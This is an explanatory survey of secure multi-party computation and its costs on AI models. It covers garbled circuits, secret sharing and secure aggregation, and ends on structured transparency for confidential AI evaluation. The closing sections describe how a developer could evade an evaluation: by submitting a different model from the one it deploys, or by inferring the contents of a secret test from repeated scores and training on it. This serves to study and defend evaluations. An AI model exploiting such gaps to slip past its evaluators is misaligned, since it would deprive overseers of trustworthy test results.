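# Secure multi-party computation and its proposed uses in AI governance

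## How secure multi-party computation works and what it guarantees

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. Rival firms could use it to calculate the average wage in their industry without sharing their payroll data. Researchers have proposed using it in AI governance to let outsiders test a model without seeing the model or revealing the test to its developer. The mathematics is much older than that proposal and isn't specific to AI.

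The problem goes back to 1982, when Andrew Yao, in *Protocols for Secure Computations*, described two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer and want to learn nothing else about each other's wealth. Suppose Alice has i million and Bob has j million, both whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice has a public key, so anyone can encrypt a number for her and only she can decrypt it. Yao's first solution runs like this:

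1. Bob picks a large random number x, encrypts it with Alice's key, subtracts j − 1 from the result and sends her what is left.
2. Alice doesn't know how much he subtracted. She decrypts ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one she received. The j-th of the ten results is Bob's x and the other nine are junk, but all ten look alike to her.
3. She reduces the ten results modulo a random prime (so that Bob can't re-encrypt them and compare), leaves the first i as they are, adds 1 to each of the rest, and sends Bob the list and the prime.
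4. Bob looks only at the j-th entry. If it still matches x, Alice has at least as much as he does. If it is off by 1, he is richer. He tells her which.

This works, but it is impractical for real fortunes because the list needs one entry for every possible amount. Yao also proved a more useful result, that two parties can privately compute any yes-or-no function that a Boolean circuit can compute, while exchanging an amount of data that grows only in proportion to the number of gates. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, such as AND and XOR (exclusive or), that each turn two bits into one. Most general-purpose protocols since then have worked on circuits.

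### What "secure" means

Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) point out in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* that if security is defined by listing everything that must not happen, one never knows when the list is complete. Such a list might include a party learning another's input, corrupting the result, or basing its own input on someone else's.

The standard definition of security is based on an imaginary trusted outsider. In this "ideal world", every party privately gives its input to the outsider, who computes the agreed function and announces only the output. A real protocol, which has no such outsider, is secure if an attacker can learn or do nothing in it that they couldn't learn or do in the ideal world.

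To prove that a protocol meets this standard, cryptographers construct a simulator, a program that receives only what the dishonest parties would have in the ideal world, which is their own inputs and outputs. From these it produces a fake record of the messages they would have seen in the real protocol. If no feasible computation can distinguish the fake record from a real one, the real messages carried no extra information, because the attacker could have generated similar messages from those inputs and outputs alone.

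The definition of secure computation took years to settle. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson proposed one in 1987. In *Secure Computation* (1991), Micali and Rogaway were still working out what it means for a network of players to compute something securely, nine years after the millionaires' problem was posed. A 2001 definition also covers protocols that run at the same time as others, which the early definitions did not.

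The guarantees depend on what the dishonest parties are assumed to do. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see, while malicious parties may deviate from it in any way. Security against semi-honest parties is the weaker guarantee, but Evans and colleagues defend it because it fits a party whom the others trust to behave now but whose stored records might later be stolen. Nearly every protocol with stronger security also starts from a semi-honest one.

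Protocols also differ in how many dishonest parties they can withstand working together. Many fast protocols assume non-colluding parties, who do not pool what they know, and these protocols lose all privacy if that assumption fails.

Security definitions for malicious parties usually don't guarantee that everyone receives the output. When two parties exchange messages, one of them gets the result first and can then stop before the other gets it. For some functions, no two-party protocol can prevent this, so designers settle for "security with abort", under which a malicious party can deny the others their output but can't give them a wrong one or see their inputs.

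### Arithmetic on shares

Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking pieces held by different parties, so that too few pieces reveal nothing about it. In the simplest version, the pieces add up to the value. Suppose Alice and Bob do their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. To share the number 7, its owner picks a random piece for Alice, say 60, and gives Bob 48, since 60 + 48 = 108, which leaves 7. Alice learns nothing from her 60, because for every value from 0 to 100 there is exactly one piece Bob could hold that would produce it, and all of those pieces are equally likely.

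Two parties can add shared numbers without sending each other any messages. If Alice and Bob share 7 as 60 and 48, and 5 as 90 and 16, with all arithmetic modulo 101, Alice adds her two pieces to get 49 and Bob adds his to get 64. The new pieces sum to 12, which is 7 + 5. Multiplying a shared number by a number that everybody knows works the same way.

Multiplying two shared values is harder. The product is (60 + 48) × (90 + 16). Alice can compute 60 × 90 and Bob can compute 48 × 16, but the cross terms 60 × 16 and 48 × 90 each need one piece from either side. Swapping pieces would reveal the secrets, so Alice and Bob have to exchange information that doesn't reveal them.

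Donald Beaver found a neat way to do this in the early 1990s. Before the real inputs arrive, the parties obtain shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random, c is their product, and nobody knows any of the three. To multiply x = 7 by y = 5 with the triple a = 3, b = 4, c = 12, the parties compute shares of x − a and y − b and open them, meaning that they announce their pieces. Everyone now sees that x − a = 4 and y − b = 1. Since x = 4 + a and y = 1 + b,

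xy = c + 4·b + 1·a + 4·1 = 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35.

Each term on the right is either public or a shared value times a public number, so each party can compute its share of the product on its own. Only one of them, here Alice, adds the public term 4·1.

| Value (modulo 101) | Alice's piece | Bob's piece | Where the pieces come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 7 | 60 | 48 | input |
| y = 5 | 90 | 16 | input |
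| a = 3 | 20 | 84 | prepared in advance |
| b = 4 | 77 | 28 | prepared in advance |
| c = 12 | 50 | 63 | prepared in advance |
| x − a = 4 | 40 | 65 | subtraction, then opened |
| y − b = 1 | 13 | 89 | subtraction, then opened |
| xy = 35 | 79 | 57 | local arithmetic |

The opened numbers 4 and 1 reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and unknown to the parties. Any value of x could have produced the 4, given a matching value of a. This protection holds only if each mask is used once. If the parties used the same a to mask a second secret, the two opened numbers would reveal the difference between the secrets. Each multiplication therefore uses up a new triple. It also requires each party to announce two numbers.

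Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share a round of messages, so the number of rounds grows with the depth of the circuit, which is the length of the longest chain of multiplications that each need the previous result. Addition modulo 2 is XOR and multiplication modulo 2 is AND, so these two operations are enough to compute any Boolean circuit.

### Garbled circuits and oblivious transfer

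The other main approach, the garbled circuit, avoids the long chain of rounds. One party prepares an encrypted form of a logic circuit, and another evaluates it without seeing the values inside.

For a single AND gate, Alice, the garbler, picks two random strings, called labels, for each of the three wires. One label stands for 0 and the other for 1. She then makes a four-row table, with one row for each combination of input bits. In each row she encrypts the correct output label, using the two matching input labels together as the key. Three rows hold the output label for 0, and the row for inputs 1 and 1 holds the output label for 1. She shuffles the rows and sends Bob the table.

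Bob, the evaluator, has one label for each of a gate's two input wires, and together they let him decrypt exactly one row of the gate's table. Random extra bits on the labels identify that row, so he doesn't have to try all four. The row contains an output label, which he uses as an input to the next gate. Along the way, he doesn't learn whether a label stands for 0 or 1, and he never holds both labels of any wire. After the last gate, he reads the result using Alice's list of what the final output labels mean.

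Bob also needs the labels for his own input bits, which only Alice has. He can't tell her his bits, and she can't send him both labels for each wire, because he could then run the circuit on several inputs and compare the results. Oblivious transfer solves this problem. The sender offers two messages, and the receiver gets the one he chooses without learning anything about the other or revealing his choice. In a simple version, Bob generates a public key with a matching private key, and a second public key for which he has no private key. He sends Alice both public keys, placing the one with the matching private key first if his bit is 0 and second if it is 1. Alice encrypts the label for 0 under the first key and the label for 1 under the second. Bob can decrypt only the label for his bit, and Alice can't tell which one that is because the two public keys look the same to her.

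That version also shows how much more damage malicious parties can do than semi-honest ones. A cheating Bob can generate two proper pairs and read both labels without Alice being able to tell. A cheating Alice can do worse by garbling a different circuit, such as one that outputs Bob's input, and the encrypted tables will look no different. One defence is for Alice to garble many copies of the circuit, so that Bob can pick some at random, make her open them for inspection, and use the rest. This works but multiplies the work required.

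Besides its role in garbling, oblivious transfer can supply the cross terms that make multiplication on shares difficult. Joe Kilian proved in 1988 that parties who have oblivious transfer can use it to compute any function securely without further assumptions.

### The results of 1986 to 1988

Yao described garbled circuits in a talk presenting his 1986 paper. The technique does not appear in that paper or in his 1982 paper, although people often cite them for it. Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway (2012), in *Garbling Schemes*, trace the first written account to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1987) and the name to Beaver, Micali and Rogaway (1990). Lindell and Pinkas (2006), in *A Proof of Security of Yao's Protocol for Two-Party Computation*, published a full proof that was, to their knowledge, the first explicit one in print.

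The 1987 paper by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also showed that any number of parties can securely compute any function, even if some of them are malicious, and that everyone is guaranteed to get the output if a majority is honest. Cryptographers call the paper's protocol GMW. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the attacker's computer to solve.

A year later two teams removed that assumption. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Wigderson (BGW), and independently David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, showed that parties with a private channel between every pair can compute any function securely against attackers with unlimited computing power, provided that fewer than a third of the parties are malicious. If the dishonest parties are only semi-honest, the BGW protocol is secure as long as they make up fewer than half. Later work achieved security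 against malicious parties with the same limit of fewer than half, provided that the parties can also broadcast reliably to everyone.

The limit of one half comes from the kind of sharing these protocols use, which Adi Shamir invented in 1979. With three parties, one of whom may be dishonest, the owner of the secret 7 hides it as the starting height of a random line, say 7 + 3t, and gives the parties the heights at t = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. (The real protocol again works modulo a prime.) Any two points fix the line, and one point alone says nothing about where it starts. Share 5 in the same way on the line 5 + 2t, as 7, 9 and 11. If each party now multiplies its two pieces, the results are 70, 117 and 176. These lie on a curve that starts at 35, the right answer, but the curve is a parabola, and it takes three points to fix a parabola:

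3 × 70 − 3 × 117 + 176 = 35.

Three parties have three points, which is enough to recover the product, while two parties would have one too few. More usefully, the three parties can send each other fresh shares of their points and end up with a new line that starts at 35. In general, multiplying with shares that protect against t dishonest parties takes 2t + 1 parties, so a majority must be honest.

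With an honest majority, security need not rest on any unproven hardness assumption, and a cheating party can't stop the others from getting their result. An honest majority also makes the protocols fast. With three parties and at most one of them semi-honest, the best protocols have each party send a single number per multiplication and need no oblivious transfer.

The drawback is that security now depends on who the parties are. If two of the three pool their pieces, they can read everything, and the third cannot detect this. Two parties who distrust each other, such as an AI developer and an outside evaluator, can't form an honest majority by themselves. They must either find a third party they both trust not to collude, or use a slower protocol that protects each party even if all the others are dishonest.

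| Protocol | Parties | Rounds of messages | Semi-honest parties it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuits (Yao) | 2 | fixed number | one of the two |
| GMW (1987) | 2 or more | grows with circuit depth | all but one |
| BGW (1988) | 3 or more | grows with circuit depth | fewer than half |
| Beaver, Micali and Rogaway (1990) | 2 or more | fixed number | all but one |

Whether the number of rounds is fixed or grows matters less within a data centre, where messages arrive almost at once, than between continents. According to slides from an MIT cryptography course, GMW and garbled circuits send roughly the same order of data, the number of AND gates times the key length. They differ mainly in the number of rounds and oblivious transfers. GMW needs oblivious transfers for every AND gate, while garbled circuits need them only for the evaluator's input.

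### How the protocols became practical

Secure multi-party computation was mostly theory for about twenty years. The first notable general-purpose system, Fairplay, appeared in 2004. The largest task its makers reported was finding the median of two sorted lists of ten numbers each, which took 4,383 gates and more than seven seconds. Evans and colleagues later estimated in their textbook that speed had improved more than 100,000 times since Fairplay. Some of that improvement comes from better hardware and networks, and the rest from a handful of ideas that save different resources.

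Oblivious transfer extension reduced the computation needed for large circuits. Each oblivious transfer of the kind described above needs slow public-key operations, and a large circuit may require millions of transfers. In 2003 Yuval Ishai and colleagues showed how to perform a small fixed number of these, about a hundred, and use them to produce any number of further transfers with two or three fast hash computations each. More recent versions also send less data, so the traffic grows more slowly than the number of transfers.

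Improvements to garbling mainly reduced the amount of data sent. With 128-bit labels, the four rows of a garbled gate take up 64 bytes. Later methods reduced the table to three rows and then to two, or 32 bytes, and a 2008 method removed the need for any table or encryption for XOR gates. Designers now try to write circuits with few AND gates, even if this means many more XORs. Garbling also became faster to compute once schemes used the AES cipher, for which modern processors have built-in instructions. The first scheme that Bellare and colleagues proved secure takes two AES calls to evaluate a gate.

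Preprocessing reduced the computation that remains once the inputs are known. The best-known example is SPDZ, a protocol from 2012 that withstands malicious parties even if only one party is honest. The parties use computationally intensive cryptography to make their multiplication triples beforehand, so the live phase involves little more than the arithmetic in the table of shares above. To detect cheating, SPDZ attaches a tag to every shared value, equal to the value times a secret key that the parties hold only in shares. A party who alters a piece must also alter the tag to match, and without the key they can only guess how. The preparation is still slow, but the parties can do it before anyone is waiting for a result.

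Function secret sharing reduced the number of communication rounds needed for operations such as comparison. Without it, checking whether a shared number is greater than zero takes multiple rounds, because the check breaks down into a string of AND gates, many of which have to wait for earlier ones. With function secret sharing, the parties hold pieces of the function as well as of the data. They reveal a masked version of the input, and each party evaluates its piece of the function on it to get a share of the answer. A comparison can then take a single round, but the parties do more computing locally, and someone has to prepare the pieces of the function beforehand.

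De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) benchmarked a wide range of protocols and concluded that high overhead still holds back adoption, especially where parties may be malicious. They also blame a lack of guidance on which protocol suits which task, which seems plausible given how many combinations of assumptions there are.

### Two limits that no protocol removes

Both limits follow from the definition of security, which only requires a protocol to do as well as the trusted outsider, and the outsider has the same limits.

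First, the outsider cannot know whether an input is true. If Alice says she has ten million when she has two, the outsider compares the wrong number and may announce the wrong answer. Yao observed in 1982 that no protocol can stop a participant from behaving as if she had a different value, so the most a protocol can do is prevent every other way of cheating. Remedies such as accepting only inputs signed by someone trustworthy depend on somebody having checked the input before the computation starts.

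The second limit is that the output may reveal an input. Suppose Ana and Ben use a flawless protocol to compute the average of their salaries, and the result is 60,000. Ana earns 50,000, so she doubles the average, subtracts her own salary and learns that Ben earns 70,000. She needed only the agreed output and her own salary, so she would have learned the same thing if the outsider had computed the average. With a third person in the group, Ana would learn only the sum of the other two salaries. But if one of those two left and the group ran the computation again, she could work out the salary of the one who stayed.

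The two limits can also combine. Suppose Bob lets Alice repeat the millionaires' comparison as often as she likes, and his fortune is below a billion dollars. She first enters 500 million, regardless of what she owns, then 250 or 750 million depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After thirty comparisons she knows his fortune to the dollar, even though each comparison was secure by the definition.

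## Where it has been used and what it costs on AI models

The first large practical use of MPC was an auction of sugar-beet contracts. Several thousand Danish farmers sold their beets to one company, Danisco, under contracts that fixed how much each could deliver. When the EU cut its support for beet production, the farmers needed to trade those contracts so production could move to where it paid best. They were reluctant to let Danisco run the auction, because their bids would show how productive their farms were and Danisco was renegotiating its contracts with them. But Danisco had to be involved, because it administered the contracts and held some as security for farmers' debts.

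Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* that three parties jointly played the auctioneer: Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that built the system. Each farmer's computer split the bid into encrypted shares for the three parties. No party could read a bid alone, though any two could have done so by pooling their shares.

The computation was simple. Each bid listed how much the farmer would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The three parties added up supply and demand at every price, which they could do without exchanging messages. They then found the price where the two met by comparing supply with demand at the middle price, discarding half the range and repeating, which took about 12 secure comparisons. 1,229 farmers submitted bids, containing about 9 million numbers. The parties ran the computation on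 three laptops on 14 January 2008, after the bidding had closed, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. In test runs with random bids, the laptops finished in under an hour and a half, even with 3,000 bidders.

The protocol protected only against semi-honest parties. Bogetoft and colleagues thought this was enough because none of the three suspected the others of sabotage, and none wanted responsibility for storing the bids. They considered sending all the bids to secure hardware instead, but objected that somebody has to install, update and back up the hardware, so parties with conflicting interests would still have to agree on who that should be.

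The Boston wage-gap study needed even less computation. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure the gap across local employers, who didn't want to show anyone their payrolls. Researchers at Boston University built a website where employers paste their figures into a spreadsheet. The software splits the figures into randomly masked pieces, the university's server receives only encrypted data, and the council sees only totals across all companies. The early rounds, in 2015 and 2016, involved 40 to 70 employers. One report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Boston University's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. The platform has since contributed to a statewide workforce report, according to Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*. Nobody can check individual entries for mistakes,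 so the software has to catch them before an employer submits.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation also relies on addition. It reveals the sum of many parties' values but none of the individual values. Its best-known use is in federated learning, where each phone trains a shared model on its user's data and sends a server only an update, a long list of small changes to the model. A single update can reveal something about the data behind it, but the server needs only the sum of the updates. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google described a way to hide the individual updates in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), and published a fuller version in 2017.

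Suppose phones A, B and C hold the values 5, 8 and 4, and do arithmetic modulo 100. Each pair agrees on a random mask, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Say the masks are 31 for A and B, 62 for A and C, and 17 for B and C.

| Phone | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 31 + 62 | 98 |
| B | 8 | − 31 + 17 | 94 |
| C | 4 | − 62 − 17 | 25 |

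The three numbers sent add up to 217, which is 17 modulo 100. This equals 5 + 8 + 4 because every mask is added once and subtracted once. Real updates are long lists, so each pair agrees on one random seed and expands it into as many masks as it needs.

Phones often lose their connection. If C drops out before sending anything, the server adds 98 and 94 and gets 92 modulo 100 instead of the right answer, 13, because the sum still contains C's masks. Every phone therefore secret-shares its mask seeds among the others at the start. When C drops out, A and B send the server their pieces of C's seeds. The server uses them to rebuild C's masks, 62 and 17, and subtracts these from 92 to get 13.

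This creates a problem if C was only slow, because the server now knows C's masks and can strip them from a late 25 to read the 4. Each phone therefore adds a second, private mask and secret-shares that too. The other phones help the server rebuild the private mask of a phone that finished, or the pairwise masks of a phone that dropped out, but never both for the same phone. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that this works only if the server is consistent about who dropped out. A dishonest server could tell half the phones that C had dropped out and the other half that it had finished, so the protocol includes a round of consistency checks.

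The 2017 version tolerates the loss of up to a third of the phones and less than doubles the amount of data sent, according to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019). Its main burden is the work the server does to regenerate the masks. This work grows with the square of the number of phones, according to *LightSecAgg* (2021). Google has used secure aggregation to train some of the language models behind its Android keyboard.

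The sum can still leak private data, for the same reason that Ana could work out Ben's salary. A server that secretly controls phones A and B can subtract their values from the sum to get C's. If only one phone in a group has ever typed a certain name, any change in the sum for that name came from that phone. The usual remedy is differential privacy, adding enough random noise that no one person's data makes a noticeable difference to the result, though too much noise makes the model worse.

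### Why neural networks are expensive

Private inference means running a model so that its owner does not see the user's input and the user does not see the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers and pass these lists through dozens of similar layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large matrices and applies a few non-linear functions in between.

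The matrix products require fairly little communication under MPC. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a three-party protocol in which each party holds two of the three pieces of every number. To multiply two matrices, each party multiplies and adds up the pieces it has, then sends one masked number for each entry of the result. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, but each party sends only a million numbers, in a single round (leaving aside some extra work for rounding).

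The non-linear functions, which are trivial on an ordinary computer, are slow to compute on shares. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, which takes an exponential for each score and then a division. GELU is a smooth curve that pushes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Layer normalisation divides a list by a measure of its spread, which involves a square root. The parties can only add and multiply, so they have to build each function from many smaller steps, most of which have to wait for messages.

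Dong and colleagues approximate the functions to make them faster to compute. GELU is almost exactly 0 when x is below −4 and almost exactly x when x is above 3, so the parties use two short polynomials for values in between and three secure comparisons to select the right piece. The error stays below about 0.014. For the exponential of a negative number, they compute (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings. For x = −1, this gives 0.362, compared with the true value of 0.368. The approximations hardly affect the results, with scores on three standard language tasks staying within 0.011 of the ordinary model's.

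Even looking up a word is slow under MPC. An ordinary model uses the token's number to fetch one row of a table. With MPC, fetching a single row would reveal which word the user typed, so the parties have to compare the hidden number with every entry in the vocabulary.

BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, runs in under a second unprotected but can take more than 60 seconds under MPC, with non-linear functions accounting for over 77% of the time, according to earlier measurements cited in *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026). *SecDTD* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one input can take more than 1,000 seconds over a wide-area network, where each round of messages takes much longer.

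### Homomorphic encryption and hybrid systems

Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, avoids the rounds of communication. The user sends an encrypted prompt to the developer's server, where the weights stay. The server computes on the prompt without being able to read it, and the user decrypts the answer.

The drawback is that the server must do far more computing. Encrypted data take up much more space than the original data, and the server can do only a limited number of multiplications before it must refresh the data in a slow step called bootstrapping. Non-linear functions must also be approximated by polynomials, and more accurate approximations need more multiplications.

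Hybrid systems use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and MPC for the non-linear functions. Each switch between the two takes time and messages, so designers try to limit how much data crosses over. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cuts this traffic partly by packing two numbers into each slot of an encrypted message. On models about the size of BERT, it was on average 1.3 to 9.8 times faster than three earlier hybrids.

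Long texts are a separate difficulty because a transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples that part of the work. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the transformer with Mamba, a type of model that carries a running summary through the text, so its work grows only in proportion to length. A 12-layer Mamba model still took 77.3 minutes to process 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text, on one A100 graphics processor, and 36 minutes on four.

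### From SecureML to SIGMA

In 2017, SecureML showed that two non-colluding servers could train simple models, including small neural networks, on data they held only as shares. Training is harder than inference because it repeats the computation many times, and most later work on transformers has focused on inference. CrypTen, released by Facebook researchers and described in a 2021 paper, gave machine-learning programmers a familiar interface to MPC. In 2022, Iron, a hybrid system, ran a transformer with 0.34 billion parameters (weights).

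In 2023, PUMA reached 7 billion parameters by running Meta's LLaMA-7B under secure multi-party computation. Given an eight-token prompt, it took 200 seconds to produce the first token of the answer and another 164 seconds to produce the second. Its output matched the unprotected model's. The run used three servers, each with a terabyte of memory, connected by a very fast network. The server operators also had to not collude, since any two of them could together recover the whole model.

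In 2024, SIGMA ran a model with 13 billion parameters using function secret sharing and graphics processors. Each pass through the model, which produces one token, took about 38 seconds. That figure excludes preparation by a trusted dealer, who supplies the parties with keys.

Much of this software is open source. PUMA runs on SecretFlow-SPU, a library from the Chinese company Ant Group, and SIGMA is part of Microsoft Research's EzPC. MP-SPDZ offers dozens of protocols through one programming interface, which makes it useful for comparing them. Researchers still use CrypTen, and Zhang and colleagues built their 2026 system on it. The system picks a smaller or larger model for each input without revealing the choice, which cut the running time by up to about half.

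### An audit of 62 systems

Headline speeds are a poor guide to which of these systems is best. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) covers 62 systems published between 2022 and July 2026. It records what each one protects, against whom, on which model, and what its reported time includes. It also compares all 1,891 possible pairs on eight points, such as whether both systems assume the same kind of attacker.

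Only 395 pairs had a similar workload. Of these, 277 were also equally faithful to the original model, and 58 of those also had the same threat model, privacy and cost accounting. One pair matched on all eight points, and only because one team had rebuilt the other's system. Another 92 pairs had no outright conflict but lacked some of the information.

The test is strict, and it depends on labels the researchers assigned by hand. They had a language model extract the same facts independently, and its answers matched their labels 70% of the time overall and 87% to 98% of the time on some of the most important fields. After checking the disagreements, they corrected 40 of 992 entries. The conclusion would hold even if a few labels were wrong, since counting every missing detail as a match would still make only 93 pairs comparable.

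Of the 62 systems, 49 protect both the input and the model, as a confidential test of a confidential model requires. But 55 assume semi-honest parties, and only four protect against malicious ones. An evaluator who thinks a developer might tamper with the protocol would therefore have few systems to choose from.

Among dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the largest run with conventional protection had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 and 13 billion in 2024. No larger one has been run since. One system ran a 16.4-billion-parameter model that uses about 2.8 billion of its weights at a time, and another ran a 70-billion-parameter model but encrypted only part of it. The largest public models have about a trillion parameters.

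Das and colleagues also projected what each method would cost on larger models. The table gives the time and traffic for one generated token.

| Method and system | Published, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, two parties and a dealer (SIGMA), without preparation | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB | 115 s, 58 GB | 384 s, 188 GB |
| MPC, three parties (PUMA) | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
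| Hybrid, two parties (BumbleBee) | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |
| Homomorphic (NEXUS), 32 queries at once | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| Homomorphic (NEXUS), one query (estimated) | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

Without secure multi-party computation, a model with 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds per token, so private inference would be roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand times slower.

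These figures are extrapolations. For SIGMA, the researchers fitted a curve to measurements at several model sizes. When they left out the 13-billion-parameter model, the curve predicted its time to within 7.7%. For PUMA, they scaled the time at 7 billion parameters in proportion to model size, multiplying 164 seconds by ten to get 27 minutes. If time grew more slowly or quickly than model size (with an exponent of 0.8 or 1.2), the result would be about 17 or 43 minutes. A model with 405 billion parameters is 31 times larger than any they had measurements for, and running into a memory limit could make the actual time much longer. Better protocols or hardware could also make it shorter.

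The paper identifies three bottlenecks. The first is preparation. SIGMA's dealer would have to supply about 1.4 terabytes of keys per query for a 70-billion-parameter model. Sending them over a fast local network would take 20 minutes, ten times as long as the computation itself. The second is bandwidth. Over an ordinary 100-megabit connection, the 18 to 58 gigabytes per token would take 24 to 77 minutes to send, regardless of processor speed. The third is batching. The lower times for homomorphic encryption depend on processing 32 queries together, which isn't always possible for an evaluator who needs to read each answer before writing the next question.

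### What a test would cost

Suppose an evaluator uses the three-party method to give a 70-billion-parameter model 1,000 prompts and get a 200-token answer to each, for a total of 200,000 tokens. At 27 minutes and 21 gigabytes per token, the test would take a little over ten years if run in sequence, and the parties would exchange about 4 petabytes. Without encryption, at 30 milliseconds per token, it would take less than two hours. Neither time includes reading the prompts. In PUMA's measurements, each extra prompt token added about 20 seconds, even with a 7-billion-parameter model.

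More machines would shorten the wait because the prompts are independent. With one prompt each, 1,000 groups of three servers could finish in under four days, though the total computing time would still be about 30 server-years. They couldn't go much faster, because a model has to produce each token before it can start the next. Batching several prompts on the same servers would reduce waiting by letting the prompts share rounds of messages, but the servers would still have to exchange separate data for each prompt.

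Extra servers don't reduce the traffic either. Sending 4 petabytes would take about 19 days at 20 gigabits per second, the speed of the network in PUMA's test, and more than ten years over a shared 100-megabit connection. The 4-petabyte estimate may be too high, because it scales PUMA's traffic in proportion to model size. The same projection scales BumbleBee's traffic with the square root of model size, which seems more plausible for matrix products because their traffic depends on the size of the results, not the number of weights. Scaling PUMA's traffic the same way would bring the total down to about 1.3 petabytes.

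At SIGMA's projected speed, the work would take about nine months instead of ten years, but the dealer would have to produce 280 petabytes of keys. Shortening the answers would save more time. If the 1,000 prompts were multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, the three-party method would take about 19 days for a 70-billion-parameter model, or two days for a 7-billion-parameter model, plus the time to process the questions.

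## Structured transparency and the tools proposed for it

Whoever receives a copy of information gains control over its use, and after that only the law or social pressure can restrain them. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copy problem. It arises in AI evaluation when a developer gives an evaluator a copy of a model and can no longer control what the evaluator does with it, or when an evaluator gives the developer a copy of a test and can't stop the developer from training on it.

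Structured transparency is the aim of allowing an agreed use of information while preventing other uses. People pursued this aim long before computers. A secret ballot lets officials count the votes without learning who voted for whom, and a sniffer dog can clear a bag without revealing what is in it.

Three other problems make the copy problem worse. The bundling problem is that a useful fact often comes attached to others. To prove she is old enough to enter a bar, a customer shows a driving licence that also reveals her name and address, because a birth date cut out of the card would prove nothing. The edit problem is that whoever holds information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient can't tell. The recursive enforcement problem is that a trusted third party, such as an auditor, can help with all of this but then knows everything, so somebody has to watch the auditor.

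The 2020 paper did not include the edit problem and called the last problem "recursive oversight". *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) added the edit problem when it applied the framework to AI. A 2024 revision of the original paper kept the edit problem and treated the copy problem as central, with the other three making it worse.

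Trask and colleagues accept that nothing can fully solve the copy problem, but technology can reduce the need for copies by letting people learn the answer to a question without receiving the information behind it.

### The five components

The framework divides structured transparency into five components, which Trask and colleagues illustrate with the example of a letter. The last column applies them to a harder case, where an evaluator runs a secret test on a developer's secret model.

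| Component | What it guarantees | For a letter | For a secret model and a secret test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The envelope | The developer can't see the questions, and the evaluator can't see the weights |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the inputs | Leaving sensitive details out of the letter | The scores don't give away the questions or the weights |
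| Input verification | The inputs come from a trusted source or have a stated property | The signature | The tested model is the one that customers use |
| Output verification | The computation ran as agreed | A wax seal | The score comes from the agreed test |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules without the consent of those with a stake | A safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side can run a different computation on the other's secrets |

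Some cases need only a few of these. A power company that wants statistics from smart meters needs both kinds of privacy, because detailed readings can show when people are home and which television channel they are watching. But Trask and colleagues think verification is probably unnecessary there, since nobody has a reason to falsify the data. The AI test needs all five, because a developer with a product to sell does have a reason to falsify data.

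### What MPC leaves open

MPC supplies input privacy, if the two sides can afford the computation. Each of the other components needs something more.

The developer may submit a different model from the one it deploys. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. A company could report safety results for a model whose safety fine-tuning reduced its performance, then serve customers the version without the fine-tuning. It might also switch to a smaller model later to save money. MPC can't detect any of this, because it computes on whatever the developer enters.

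If the protocol withstands malicious parties, the developer and the evaluator can be sure that the score was computed correctly from their inputs, but a customer or regulator who took no part normally gets no proof to check.

A developer who sees scores from repeated runs can learn what is on the test. Suppose the model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly. The developer then alters it to refuse any question that mentions a certain virus, runs the test again and gets 147. At least three of the questions must mention the virus. With enough runs, the developer could work out what the test covers and train the model for it.

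Differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individuals in secure aggregation, can also limit this leak. It requires that replacing any one question change the probability of each possible published score by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. One question can change the number of correct answers by at most 1, so adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to that number is enough. The distribution of this noise has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, and the typical error is about three questions, or 1.4 percentage points.

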